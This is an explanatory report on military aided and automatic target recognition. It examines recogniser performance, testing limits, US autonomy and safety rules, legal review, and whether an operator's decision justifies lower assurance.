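# Aided and automatic target recognition: does a human decision reduce the assurance a weapon needs?

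## What aided and automatic target recognition are

Target recognition software takes data from a thermal imager, video camera or radar, finds objects of military interest, and sorts them into types such as truck and tank. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly because sensors deliver more imagery than a soldier under fire can look through. The part of the software that detects and classifies objects is called the recogniser, and a designer can connect it to a weapon in two very different ways.

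A recogniser trained to find tanks in thermal images can run in a missile's seeker (the sensor and computer in its nose). After launch, it picks a tank out of the scene, and the missile homes on whatever the recogniser has picked. The sensor maker Teledyne FLIR OEM (2025) markets Prism SKR, software that does this job, for low-cost missiles, one-way drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. According to Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026), an upgraded version manages the whole mission from tasking to execution.

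In an armoured vehicle's gun sight, the same recogniser only draws a box around the tank on the gunner's screen, perhaps with a label, and the gunner decides whether to fire. The US Army's ATLAS programme has pursued a sight of this sort. Both weapons could run identical code on identical images and make the same mistakes, but with the sight, a mistake leads to a shot only if the gunner decides to fire.

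### Two names for one kind of software

The technical literature calls the first use automatic target recognition (ATR) and the second aided target recognition (AiTR). Schachter's textbook *Automatic target recognition* (2020) defines ATR in the narrow sense as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. It defines AiTR as putting a human in the decision-making loop and using the machine to reduce that person's workload. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of ten years of US Army laboratory work, treats AiTR as the subset of ATR in which a human "makes some of the decisions". That wording could cover an operator who only tells the software what to look for, although the review goes on to describe a person who confirms each annotated object. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition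 technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives a stricter definition, in which the software annotates the image and the observer makes the final decision about whether the annotation is true, whether it matters and what to do about it.

"ATR" is also the name of the whole field, including aided systems. Schachter remarks that most ATR systems are really AiTR systems in the broader context, so the label on a product or a budget line does not show who decides. For a weapon, it is more useful to define ATR narrowly, as the use in which the recogniser's result can lead to an engagement without a further human decision. In AiTR, the result is a cue (a mark, box, label or alert), and an operator decides what the object is and whether to engage it.

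Aided target recognition (AiTR) began as a fallback from autonomous operation. In 1997 Ratches and colleagues called acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal" and AiTR the less ambitious objective of the day. Their laboratory results explain why. On the same low-clutter images, the software and the human observers detected about the same share of targets on average (69% and 68%), but the software raised about 8 false alarms per square degree of view, compared with 0.23 for the humans. The software's advantage was speed. Ratches reports that a human with an aid could acquire targets in roughly a tenth of the time that a human alone needed. These figures describe the algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s and don't indicate how current ones perform, but the reasoning behind the aids has persisted. From the start, designers counted on a person to make up for a recogniser that they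 would not have trusted alone.

### From sensor data to a shot

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of Schachter's textbook, describes the basic design as two stages. First, a detector scans the whole image and flags patches that stand out from their surroundings. A classifier then rejects the patches that are clutter, such as hot ground or a gap between two trees, and assigns a type to the rest.

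Military engineers grade how specific the type is on four levels. As Ratches and colleagues define them, detection separates an object from background and noise, classification puts it in a broad class such as tracked or wheeled, recognition tells a tank from an armoured personnel carrier, and identification gives the exact model. Each level tends to need a sharper picture than the last. The review cites experiments by John Johnson, who found that a person could detect an object with one pair of lines resolved across its smaller dimension, but needed four pairs to recognise it and eight to identify it. A gunner may therefore see an object in the box well before being able to check its label.

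None of the four levels settles whether to shoot. Schachter's chapter lists the T-72 tank as an awkward case because NATO forces also have T-72s, so even a perfect identification doesn't establish whose tank it is. The problem is greater with people. Ratches notes that a soldier who has detected a person must still work out whether that person is hostile. The decision to engage is a separate step, and it is assigned differently in aided and automatic recognition.

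| Step | What it settles | Missile seeker (ATR) | Vehicle sight (AiTR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Recogniser | Recogniser cues, gunner looks |
| Classification | Tracked or wheeled? | Recogniser | Recogniser proposes, gunner checks |
| Recognition | Tank or truck? | Recogniser | Recogniser proposes, gunner checks |
| Identification | M1 or T-72? | Recogniser, if the design goes this far | Recogniser may propose, gunner checks |
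| Decision | Engage this object? | Recogniser's output, under settings fixed before launch | Gunner |
| Firing | | A person, before all the steps above | Gunner, after all the steps above |

The last row is easy to overlook. Ratches and colleagues take a "fire-and-forget" missile that locks on after launch as the most sophisticated example of ATR. The crew fires first, and the recogniser then finds the candidates, chooses one, tracks it and selects the aim point, without anyone needing to see an image of the target. A person still chose to launch in this direction and against this kind of target, but did so before the recogniser had produced anything, and so could not catch an error in its output. With aided recognition, the gunner decides after the recogniser has produced its output, about one particular object, with the cue on the screen. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy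 in weapons, makes a closely related distinction based on who selects the target.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A recogniser typically scores each candidate object on how much it resembles a target, and reports those that score above a set decision threshold. A report on a real target is a detection, or hit. A real target that scores too low is a miss, and a report on anything else is a false alarm. The probability of detection is the number of hits divided by the number of real targets, and the probability of a miss is one minus that. The probability of a false alarm is the number of false alarms divided by the number of opportunities for one. Field testers usually give a rate per square degree of view or per square kilometre instead, because they can't count opportunities cleanly in an open landscape. The probability of detection is uninformative on its own, because a recogniser that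 reported a target at every pixel would reach 100%.

Signal detection theory, which grew up around radar, separates two things that these counts mix together. Sensitivity is how far apart the scores of targets and non-targets lie. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, with means $\mu_T$ for targets and $\mu_N$ for non-targets, then sensitivity is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_N}{\sigma}$$

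The threshold is where the designer cuts. Moving it trades misses against false alarms and leaves sensitivity as it was.

In an invented example, a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks, so the base rate is 2%. Non-targets score 0 on average and tanks score $d'$, with $\sigma$ equal to 1.

| Sensitivity | Threshold | Tanks found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Share of cues that are right |
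|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 155 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | 22 | 43% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but also loses seven tanks. Only the more sensitive recogniser finds those tanks while keeping false alarms low, and more than half of its cues are still wrong because non-tanks outnumber tanks by 49 to 1. The base rate matters as much as the software. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were tanks, the recogniser in the first row would be right in 84% of its cues instead of 10%. A test set with many tanks can therefore make a recogniser look far more trustworthy than a gunner would find it on a road where tanks are rare.

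The right threshold depends on the use. In a seeker, a false alarm can lead to a strike on the wrong object. In a sight, it first wastes the gunner's time, and Ratches reports that false alarms in ground combat scenes can be so frequent that operators switch the aid off. If the gunner believes a false alarm and fires, the shot gives away the vehicle's position and hits whatever the aid marked. Testers also sometimes score an aid more leniently. The chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* allows them to excuse a detection that falls in the gap between two adjacent vehicles when the system only has to show the region to an operator, who would see both vehicles anyway.

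### Templates and learned recognisers

Many older recognisers worked by template matching, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as finding the parts of an image that match a given pattern. The program moves a small stored picture across the image and computes how much the pixels differ at each position. It can repeat this with the image at several sizes, since a distant tank looks small. The Army systems that Ratches and colleagues reviewed compared each candidate region with stored templates of every target type, after adjusting for pose and scale, and chose the closest match. An engineer can list the templates in such a system and work out why any image got its score.

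A learned recogniser is trained on labelled images instead of being given such a list. Its developers show a neural network a large number of these images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs agree with the labels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, contrasts traditional methods, whose features engineers designed by hand, with deep learning, which optimises the features from end to end. A network can therefore cope with variation that nobody thought to write a template for. But because nobody chose the features, nobody can simply read off whether the network recognises a tank by the outline of its hull or by the churned mud in which the training tanks happened to stand.

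Template matchers and hand-built classifiers also fail on unfamiliar data, and Ratches and colleagues saw the statistical classifiers of the 1980s degrade badly when new targets or conditions appeared. It is harder to predict where a learned recogniser will fail.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of modern detectors, which their developers had trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed at sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell "person" from "vehicle". The best reached an average precision of 29.3%. This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of the boxes it draws are right, and a box counts as right if it overlaps the true one well enough. Extra training on drone footage of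 Chinese cities raised one model's score on the aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1% but cut its score on the ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%.

These results are weak evidence of how fielded military recognisers perform, because none of the models had trained on military data and some boxes scored lower only because they left out a gun barrel. All the aerial footage also came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and landscape can't be separated. Still, the same additional training improved results in one setting and worsened them in another, and finding this out required a labelled test set from each.

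### What it takes to show that a recogniser is good enough

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. The assurance burden is the amount of testing, analysis and review that a military requires before it fields the system. Verification checks the system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system also does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is sufficient.

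Verifying a recogniser is fairly straightforward. Testers run it on images kept out of the training set and plot the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Ratches describes how they then compare this curve with the one the weapon's requirement specifies. According to Schachter, independent evaluation, blind laboratory tests and field tests are the usual way to decide whether a system is deployable.

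Learned recognisers are hard to certify because they are hard to validate. An ROC curve describes one recogniser's performance with a particular training set and test set, and a change of target, background or weather can produce a different curve. Test results can bound an error rate only for data drawn in the same way as the test data. If a recogniser produces no false alarms on 3,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about one in a thousand for images of that kind, but the result does not support the same claim for a snowfield that the test left out or a decoy built after the test. For radar recognition, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* finds that researchers have still not systematically verified how detectors generalise to bad weather and to partly hidden or deformed targets. Schachter warns that naively designed recognisers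 "can fail in unexpected and spectacular ways".

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to confirm by testing. To confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish what was actually on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which Schachter considers infeasible. Simulation has its own limits. Ratches reports that when Army researchers compared real and synthetic imagery, detection rates were similar but false-alarm rates differed, probably because the synthetic backgrounds triggered false alarms in different places. Newer image generators may have narrowed the gap, but they would still need to be checked against real scenes, especially for false alarms.

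With the seeker, all of this bears on the recogniser, because no person reviews its output before the strike. With the sight, a gunner might reject a wrong box, and militaries have often asked for less proof for that reason. How good a reason it is depends on how often gunners reject wrong boxes, which no test of the software alone can measure. Does a human decision between the cue and the shot reduce the assurance a weapon needs, or does it make the operator a second component that needs assurance too?

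## What the rules relax when an operator selects the target

American rules already relax some requirements when an operator selects a weapon's targets. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons waives one layer of approval, and its safety standard requires less software analysis, at least if the operator has time to check. Legal review covers weapons whether or not an operator selects the targets, but it may not cover a tool that only gives advice. None of these rules exempts a recogniser from testing once it is part of a weapon.

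### Who selects the target

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. President Trump has since ordered a new version. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 wording is the latest known to be public.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) divides weapons into two classes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It remains autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, had "human operator" where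 the 2023 one has "operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem.

Under the Department of Defense glossary, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition at the end of its flight, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A gun sight that draws boxes around tanks is a clear example of a semi-autonomous weapon.

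The directive counts "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Its division between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore differs from the division between automatic and aided target recognition.

Suppose a crew spots a column of enemy tanks, chooses that column and launches a missile whose recogniser will pick one tank from it. Nobody checks the pick, yet the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew sends the same missile to search a valley for any tank of a given model, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, because a type of target does not count as a specific target group. (How far a "specific target group" can stretch is unclear.)

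So a weapon can get the lighter treatment even if the human decision does not check the recogniser's choice. The gunner can reject a wrong cue, but the missile's crew can guard against a wrong pick only by knowing what else is in the area. If a bus has joined the column by the time the seeker switches on, the crew's earlier choice does not stop the recogniser from picking the bus. The directive puts both weapons in one class, although the argument that a person will catch the software's mistakes fits only the gunner's weapon.

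### The senior review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

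At the first point, the officials must verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intended, and that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. They also check that test plans exist. At the second point, they look for results, including evidence that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

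The Department of Defense includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs this review. A yes to any of these questions lets the programme skip it:

- Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it intended to be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that attacks only materiel, and defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
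- Is it a similar system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

The second and third exemptions from senior review are for weapons that select their own targets, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The Pentagon accepts a supervised machine decision in these cases because the targets are objects and the attack may leave no time for anything else. An exemption therefore doesn't prove that the Pentagon trusts a human check, since it also exempts weapons for other reasons.

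Weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" need senior review. The exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. A turret that normally waits for the gunner but can be set to select targets and fire by itself therefore needs the review, even if the first unit to receive it plans never to use that setting.

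The flow chart is looser because its test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. A programme office might read that as covering a turret that could fire on its own but whose manual forbids it. Because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, but the exemption depends on what its makers and users intend, it is unclear which applies to a weapon restrained only by policy. The directive does require acquisition guidance to have programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

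### Testing stays

Under the directive's section on verification, validation and testing, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing against adversaries who adapt. If the weapon includes AI, testers must show that it is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing. An army that retrains its gun sight to recognise a new tank must therefore test the sight again, even if a gunner still selects the target.

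| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval before formal development and before fielding | No | Yes |
| Verification and validation of hardware and software | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic developmental and operational testing | Yes | Yes |
| Further testing after changes | Yes | Yes |
| System safety work under MIL-STD-882E | Yes | Yes |
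| Operator training and an understandable interface | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes, with a preliminary review before formal development |

The formal difference, then, is that a semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior review. This helps a programme manager, because officials outside the programme have two fewer opportunities to stop the weapon. It also means that three senior officials no longer have to satisfy themselves that the test evidence is adequate. The weapon still goes through the ordinary acquisition process, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation still assesses programmes under that office's oversight.

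A programme office could also relax the standard informally, because the Department of Defense sets no error rate that a recogniser must achieve. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels". The office could argue that a recogniser with many false alarms is acceptable in a sight because gunners will reject most of them. The directive neither forbids nor endorses that argument, but its glossary makes the argument harder to take for granted, because it lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. If a gunner accepts a false cue and destroys a bus, the weapon system has failed in the directive's sense. Testers who measured only the recogniser would not know how often to expect such failures.

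Both classes must also follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### Recognisers outside the directive

A recogniser can fall outside these requirements if it is not part of a weapon. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It refers to its own dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as one or more weapons with the equipment, personnel and other support needed for self-sufficiency.

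A sight built into an armoured vehicle's gun fairly clearly meets that definition. But an artillery headquarters could run the same recogniser on a laptop to search drone video and list suspected vehicles. An officer would read the list and pass coordinates to a battery. Because the guns work without the laptop, its owner could reasonably argue that the tool is not a weapon system and that the directive's testing section does not apply. Other Pentagon rules on software and AI would still apply, but they are not designed around the risk of hitting the wrong target.

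This result is odd if the proof required is meant to match the danger. The officer at headquarters may know less about the object than a gunner looking at it through a sight, and a false cue can kill the same people in either case. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap for software that selects targets. It would help less with a tool that only produces a list, because the tool's defenders would reply that the officer does the selecting.

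### How the safety standard treats a cue

The directive requires the military services to do their system safety work under Military Standard 882E, usually written MIL-STD-882E. This is the Pentagon's general method for finding hazards and deciding how much work each one deserves. Engineers rate a hardware hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Software makes the second half difficult, because there is seldom a useful failure history from which to estimate a probability. For software, the standard combines severity with the amount of control that the software has. Engineers assign each function to one of five control categories, paraphrased in this table:

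| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility that a person or other controller will detect a fault and intervene in time |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent harm |
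| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or other controller must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, though avoiding harm does not require the operator to act |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-significant information |

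"Semi-autonomous" means something different in the safety standard than in Directive 3000.09. A gun sight that is semi-autonomous under the directive, because the gunner selects the target, may well belong in category 3 or 4 of the standard.

The category and the severity of the possible harm together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
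|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis, but both keep the in-depth tests. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work once safety engineers have confirmed the rating. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, so the first column of results applies to a lethal weapon.

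The same recogniser could be used in three ways. In the first, it runs in a missile that picks its target after launch, and no one can call the missile back. This use is category 1, with an index of 1. An abort button might move the recogniser to category 2, if the operator had time to notice a wrong pick and press it. The index would still be 1, because the matrix assigns both categories the same index when the harm is catastrophic.

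In the second use, the recogniser draws a box in a gun sight, and the gunner has half a minute to study the object. Category 4 seems to fit, because the gunner uses the information to decide whether to fire and does not have to act to avoid a wrong shot. That category gives an index of 3.

A more cautious engineer could object that a cue in a lethal decision is safety-critical information, which suggests category 3 and an index of 2. Category 3 also assumes several independent safeguards, and the gunner's look at the object may be a poor safeguard. If the gunner sees only the thermal image that the recogniser processed, whatever led the software to classify a warm tractor as a tank may also mislead the gunner. A second sensor or a radio check with friendly units would be much better evidence of independence.

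In the third use, the gunner sees the same box in the same sight but has only two seconds to act. The lower categories make sense because somebody can detect a fault before it does harm, and a gunner who has time only to obey or ignore the box can't do that. It is therefore hard to defend a literal reading, on which nothing has changed because the gunner still pulls the trigger and can avoid a wrong shot by waiting. For a wrong shot, the recogniser's control is close to category 1. For the opposite danger, that the crew dies because the recogniser failed to mark an attacker, the sight is a display that demands immediate action, which is category 2. Both have an index of 1.

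| Use of the recogniser | Plausible control category | Index if the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the target after launch | 1 | 1 |
| Cues a gunner who has time to check | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Cues a gunner who has no time to check | 1 or 2, by the reasoning above | 1 |

An engineer who rates the sights by who pulls the trigger would give both the lower rating. An engineer who rates them by whether the gunner can detect an error would give the hurried gunner's sight the same rating as the missile. The second approach is closer to the purpose of the categories, but it requires evidence that isn't in the recogniser's code: how long gunners take to check a box and how long they will have in combat.

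The reduction is also smaller than it looks for a learned recogniser. At index 3 instead of 1, engineers do not have to analyse the detailed design and the code, but for a neural network that analysis reveals little about which objects it will mistake for tanks. They must still run the in-depth tests, which are more informative and often require expensive field data. Only index 4 would remove those tests, and no category that fits a lethal cue leads to index 4.

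### Legal review and tools that only advise

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews when the services acquire, procure or modify both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Adding a recogniser to an existing gun sight could therefore require a legal review as a modification, even though the gunner still makes the decision.

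The human decision probably makes that review easier to pass. Lawyers must establish, among other things, whether a crew can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. With an aided sight, much of that ability comes from the gunner, who looks and aims. When the recogniser selects the target, it has to distinguish tanks from buses well enough by itself, and its false-alarm rate becomes part of the legal case. Both weapons are reviewed, but the recogniser in the sight can meet a lower standard, provided the lawyers are right about what gunners do.

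Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 reviews should cover tools that are separate from any weapon. Klaudia Klonowska, a scholar of international law, has argued that they should extend to AI decision-support systems because of how far these can shape an attack. The words "means or method of warfare" give her view some support, since they plainly cover more than explosives. Opponents argue that a cue injures nobody, and that armies do not review every map or pair of binoculars as a weapon. That comparison works best for tools that only improve the picture, and gets weaker as a tool comes closer to recommending a strike, as when it picks out a building and labels it a command post.

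Pentagon practice on counter-drone systems leans towards the narrower view. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Passive sensors and other systems that are not weapons will not undergo extensive review.

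The same memo, as ExecutiveGov describes it, bars a service from redoing a safety review that already covers a given system and "use case", unless the system has since changed in a way that adds danger. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The phrase "use case" could matter a great deal for recognition software. A review of software that cues an operator should not clear it to trigger an interceptor if those are different use cases, but it might if officials treat both as drone detection.

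### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

President Trump ordered the new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review of the directive every year after that. Public reporting into November does not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline. If it has issued a new text, that text now applies, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may have changed.

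The order gives few clues about the new directive's likely content. The directive has to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review could easily be counted as one. The same policy requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, with testing and validation to show it. The memorandum does not mention cueing, target selection or the exemption. It also orders standard methods for testing and validating AI across national security agencies. That provision may matter more for the laptop at headquarters, because the methods could apply to tools that the directive leaves out.

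There is also some confusion about what the existing directive requires. The 2023 text does not require a human to always be in the loop. It requires appropriate levels of human judgment, defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and sets out how to get them approved. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release such a weapon, without seeing any of the targets it then chooses. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

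*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update to the definitions. Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration tasked with updating the directive in 2022, was fairly relaxed about the new revision when he spoke to NOTUS. He said he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields, and that the current text was drafted to adapt to new technology. He still saw a case for Congress to require by law a human role in decisions about force.

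### The defence authorisation bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 would turn the existing review process into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and take manual control, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

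For aided recognition, the records and the repository could be the most useful parts. A log that paired each cue with the gunner's decision would show how often people accept wrong cues in service, provided that someone later established what the objects were. The repository would collect evidence of human checks working if the Pentagon counts a false cue that the gunner rejected as a near miss. It would miss most of that evidence if only shots that narrowly missed the wrong people count.

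The human-judgment provision is less informative. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not spell out what that judgment would look like. The provision might cover planning tools that the directive leaves out. Liang presents the required controls as an attempt to elaborate the principle. They describe what the equipment must make possible, but not how much time an operator should have to look at a cue or what the operator should know about the target before accepting it. Liang also notes that the bill would have the operational test office confirm that these systems work, and that the Pentagon has cut the office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

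The House version would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it more of the detail. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed, and by mid-November the Senate had not returned to it. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected Congress to settle it at the same time as the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

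## The case that a human decision makes a weaker recogniser acceptable

The rules set no maximum error rate, so each programme has to argue for its own. Those who build and buy aided systems count on the gunner to reject most wrong cues. In 2011, Ratches similarly predicted that aided recognition would mature sooner than automatic recognition because designers could leave the higher-level decisions to a person. Major Dave Hickox, whose US Army division has been trying out AI for targeting, takes a similar view. According to UNIAN's *Це не соус для салату*, he expects the AI to have flaws and thinks adaptable humans can deal with them.

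### What the operator contributes

The most common argument is that an operator knows things the sensor can't detect. Don Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, called the aid "a second set of eyes that's just really fast" in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). He explained that the software might flag a person who seems to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier has to work out whether that person is hostile. The answer may depend on a radio message about a friendly patrol, or on what the crew hears with the hatch open. Ryan McCarthy, then the Army's undersecretary, also wanted to keep a human in the loop because "a human can understand context".

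Context helps with some errors more than others. A gunner may learn by radio that the tank in the box is friendly, but a radio message won't settle whether a hot shape at the edge of a wood is a tank or a tractor. To catch that kind of error, the gunner has to judge the image better than the software did, or at least make different mistakes. Ratches and colleagues found some evidence of both. When people and algorithms sorted detected vehicles into eight types, the people were right 59% of the time on average and the algorithms 29%, and the two confused different vehicles. With only three types, the algorithms did about as well as the people (71% for the algorithms, 66% for the people). Recognisers have changed a great deal since the 1990s, so a programme would need to check whether its gunners and its software still err on different objects.

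Advocates also point out that a false cue does little harm if the gunner rejects it. Rejecting 50 false cues at five seconds each takes about four minutes of the gunner's attention, whereas 50 false alarms in missile seekers could lead to 50 strikes on the wrong objects.

The crew can also keep searching for targets themselves, so they may still find one that the recogniser misses. Reago's engineers said that crews would still train mainly to use their own eyes and ears, and that they could add objects to the aid's list, delete them or switch the aid off. Advocates can also argue that an aided crew should be compared with an unaided one, which makes mistakes too. Ratches and colleagues cite the friendly-fire losses of the 1991 Gulf War as proof that armies needed a more reliable way to identify vehicles. Don Widener of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems claims that soldiers with an aid always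 beat soldiers without one in tests, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025). His company sells such an aid, and he gave no figures. But a programme that could demonstrate this advantage could justify the aid without proving that the recogniser is fit to act alone.

Accountability is partly a legal argument, because an army can court-martial a gunner but not an algorithm. It may also affect how carefully gunners check the recogniser's cues. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that soldiers would be more cautious if they were trained to expect a court-martial for every dead civilian or friendly soldier. That caution could reduce the share of false cues they accept, but it could also make them slower to fire at real targets.

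Finally, putting an aid into service early gives engineers data they can't easily get otherwise. An Army request to industry, quoted in The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, cited "a shortage of data relevant to the problem space". Vehicles in service would record the terrain, weather and targets that matter, and each decision by a gunner could supply a label. Someone would still have to establish what the objects were, because if a gunner mistakes a tractor for a tank, retraining on that label will make the recogniser more likely to repeat the mistake.

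### One thousand objects

The value of the human decision depends on how often operators reject false cues. Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects a target with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm on a non-target with probability 0.05. On average it produces 9 true cues and about 50 false ones (990 × 0.05 = 49.5).

An operator then looks at every cue and accepts 95% of the true ones. The number of wrong engagements is

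$$W = N \times p_F \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of non-targets, $p_F$ is the false-alarm probability and $a$ is the false-cue acceptance rate, the share of false cues that the operator wrongly accepts.

| Who decides | Targets engaged (of 10) | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the cues | 9.0 | 50 | 85% |
| Operator accepts 50% of false cues | 8.6 | 25 | 74% |
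| Operator accepts 20% of false cues | 8.6 | 10 | 54% |
| Operator accepts 2% of false cues | 8.6 | 1 | 10% |

An operator who accepts only 2% of false cues prevents 49 of every 50 wrong engagements and loses less than half a target on average. An operator who accepts 20% still prevents most wrong engagements, but more than half of the shots hit the wrong thing.

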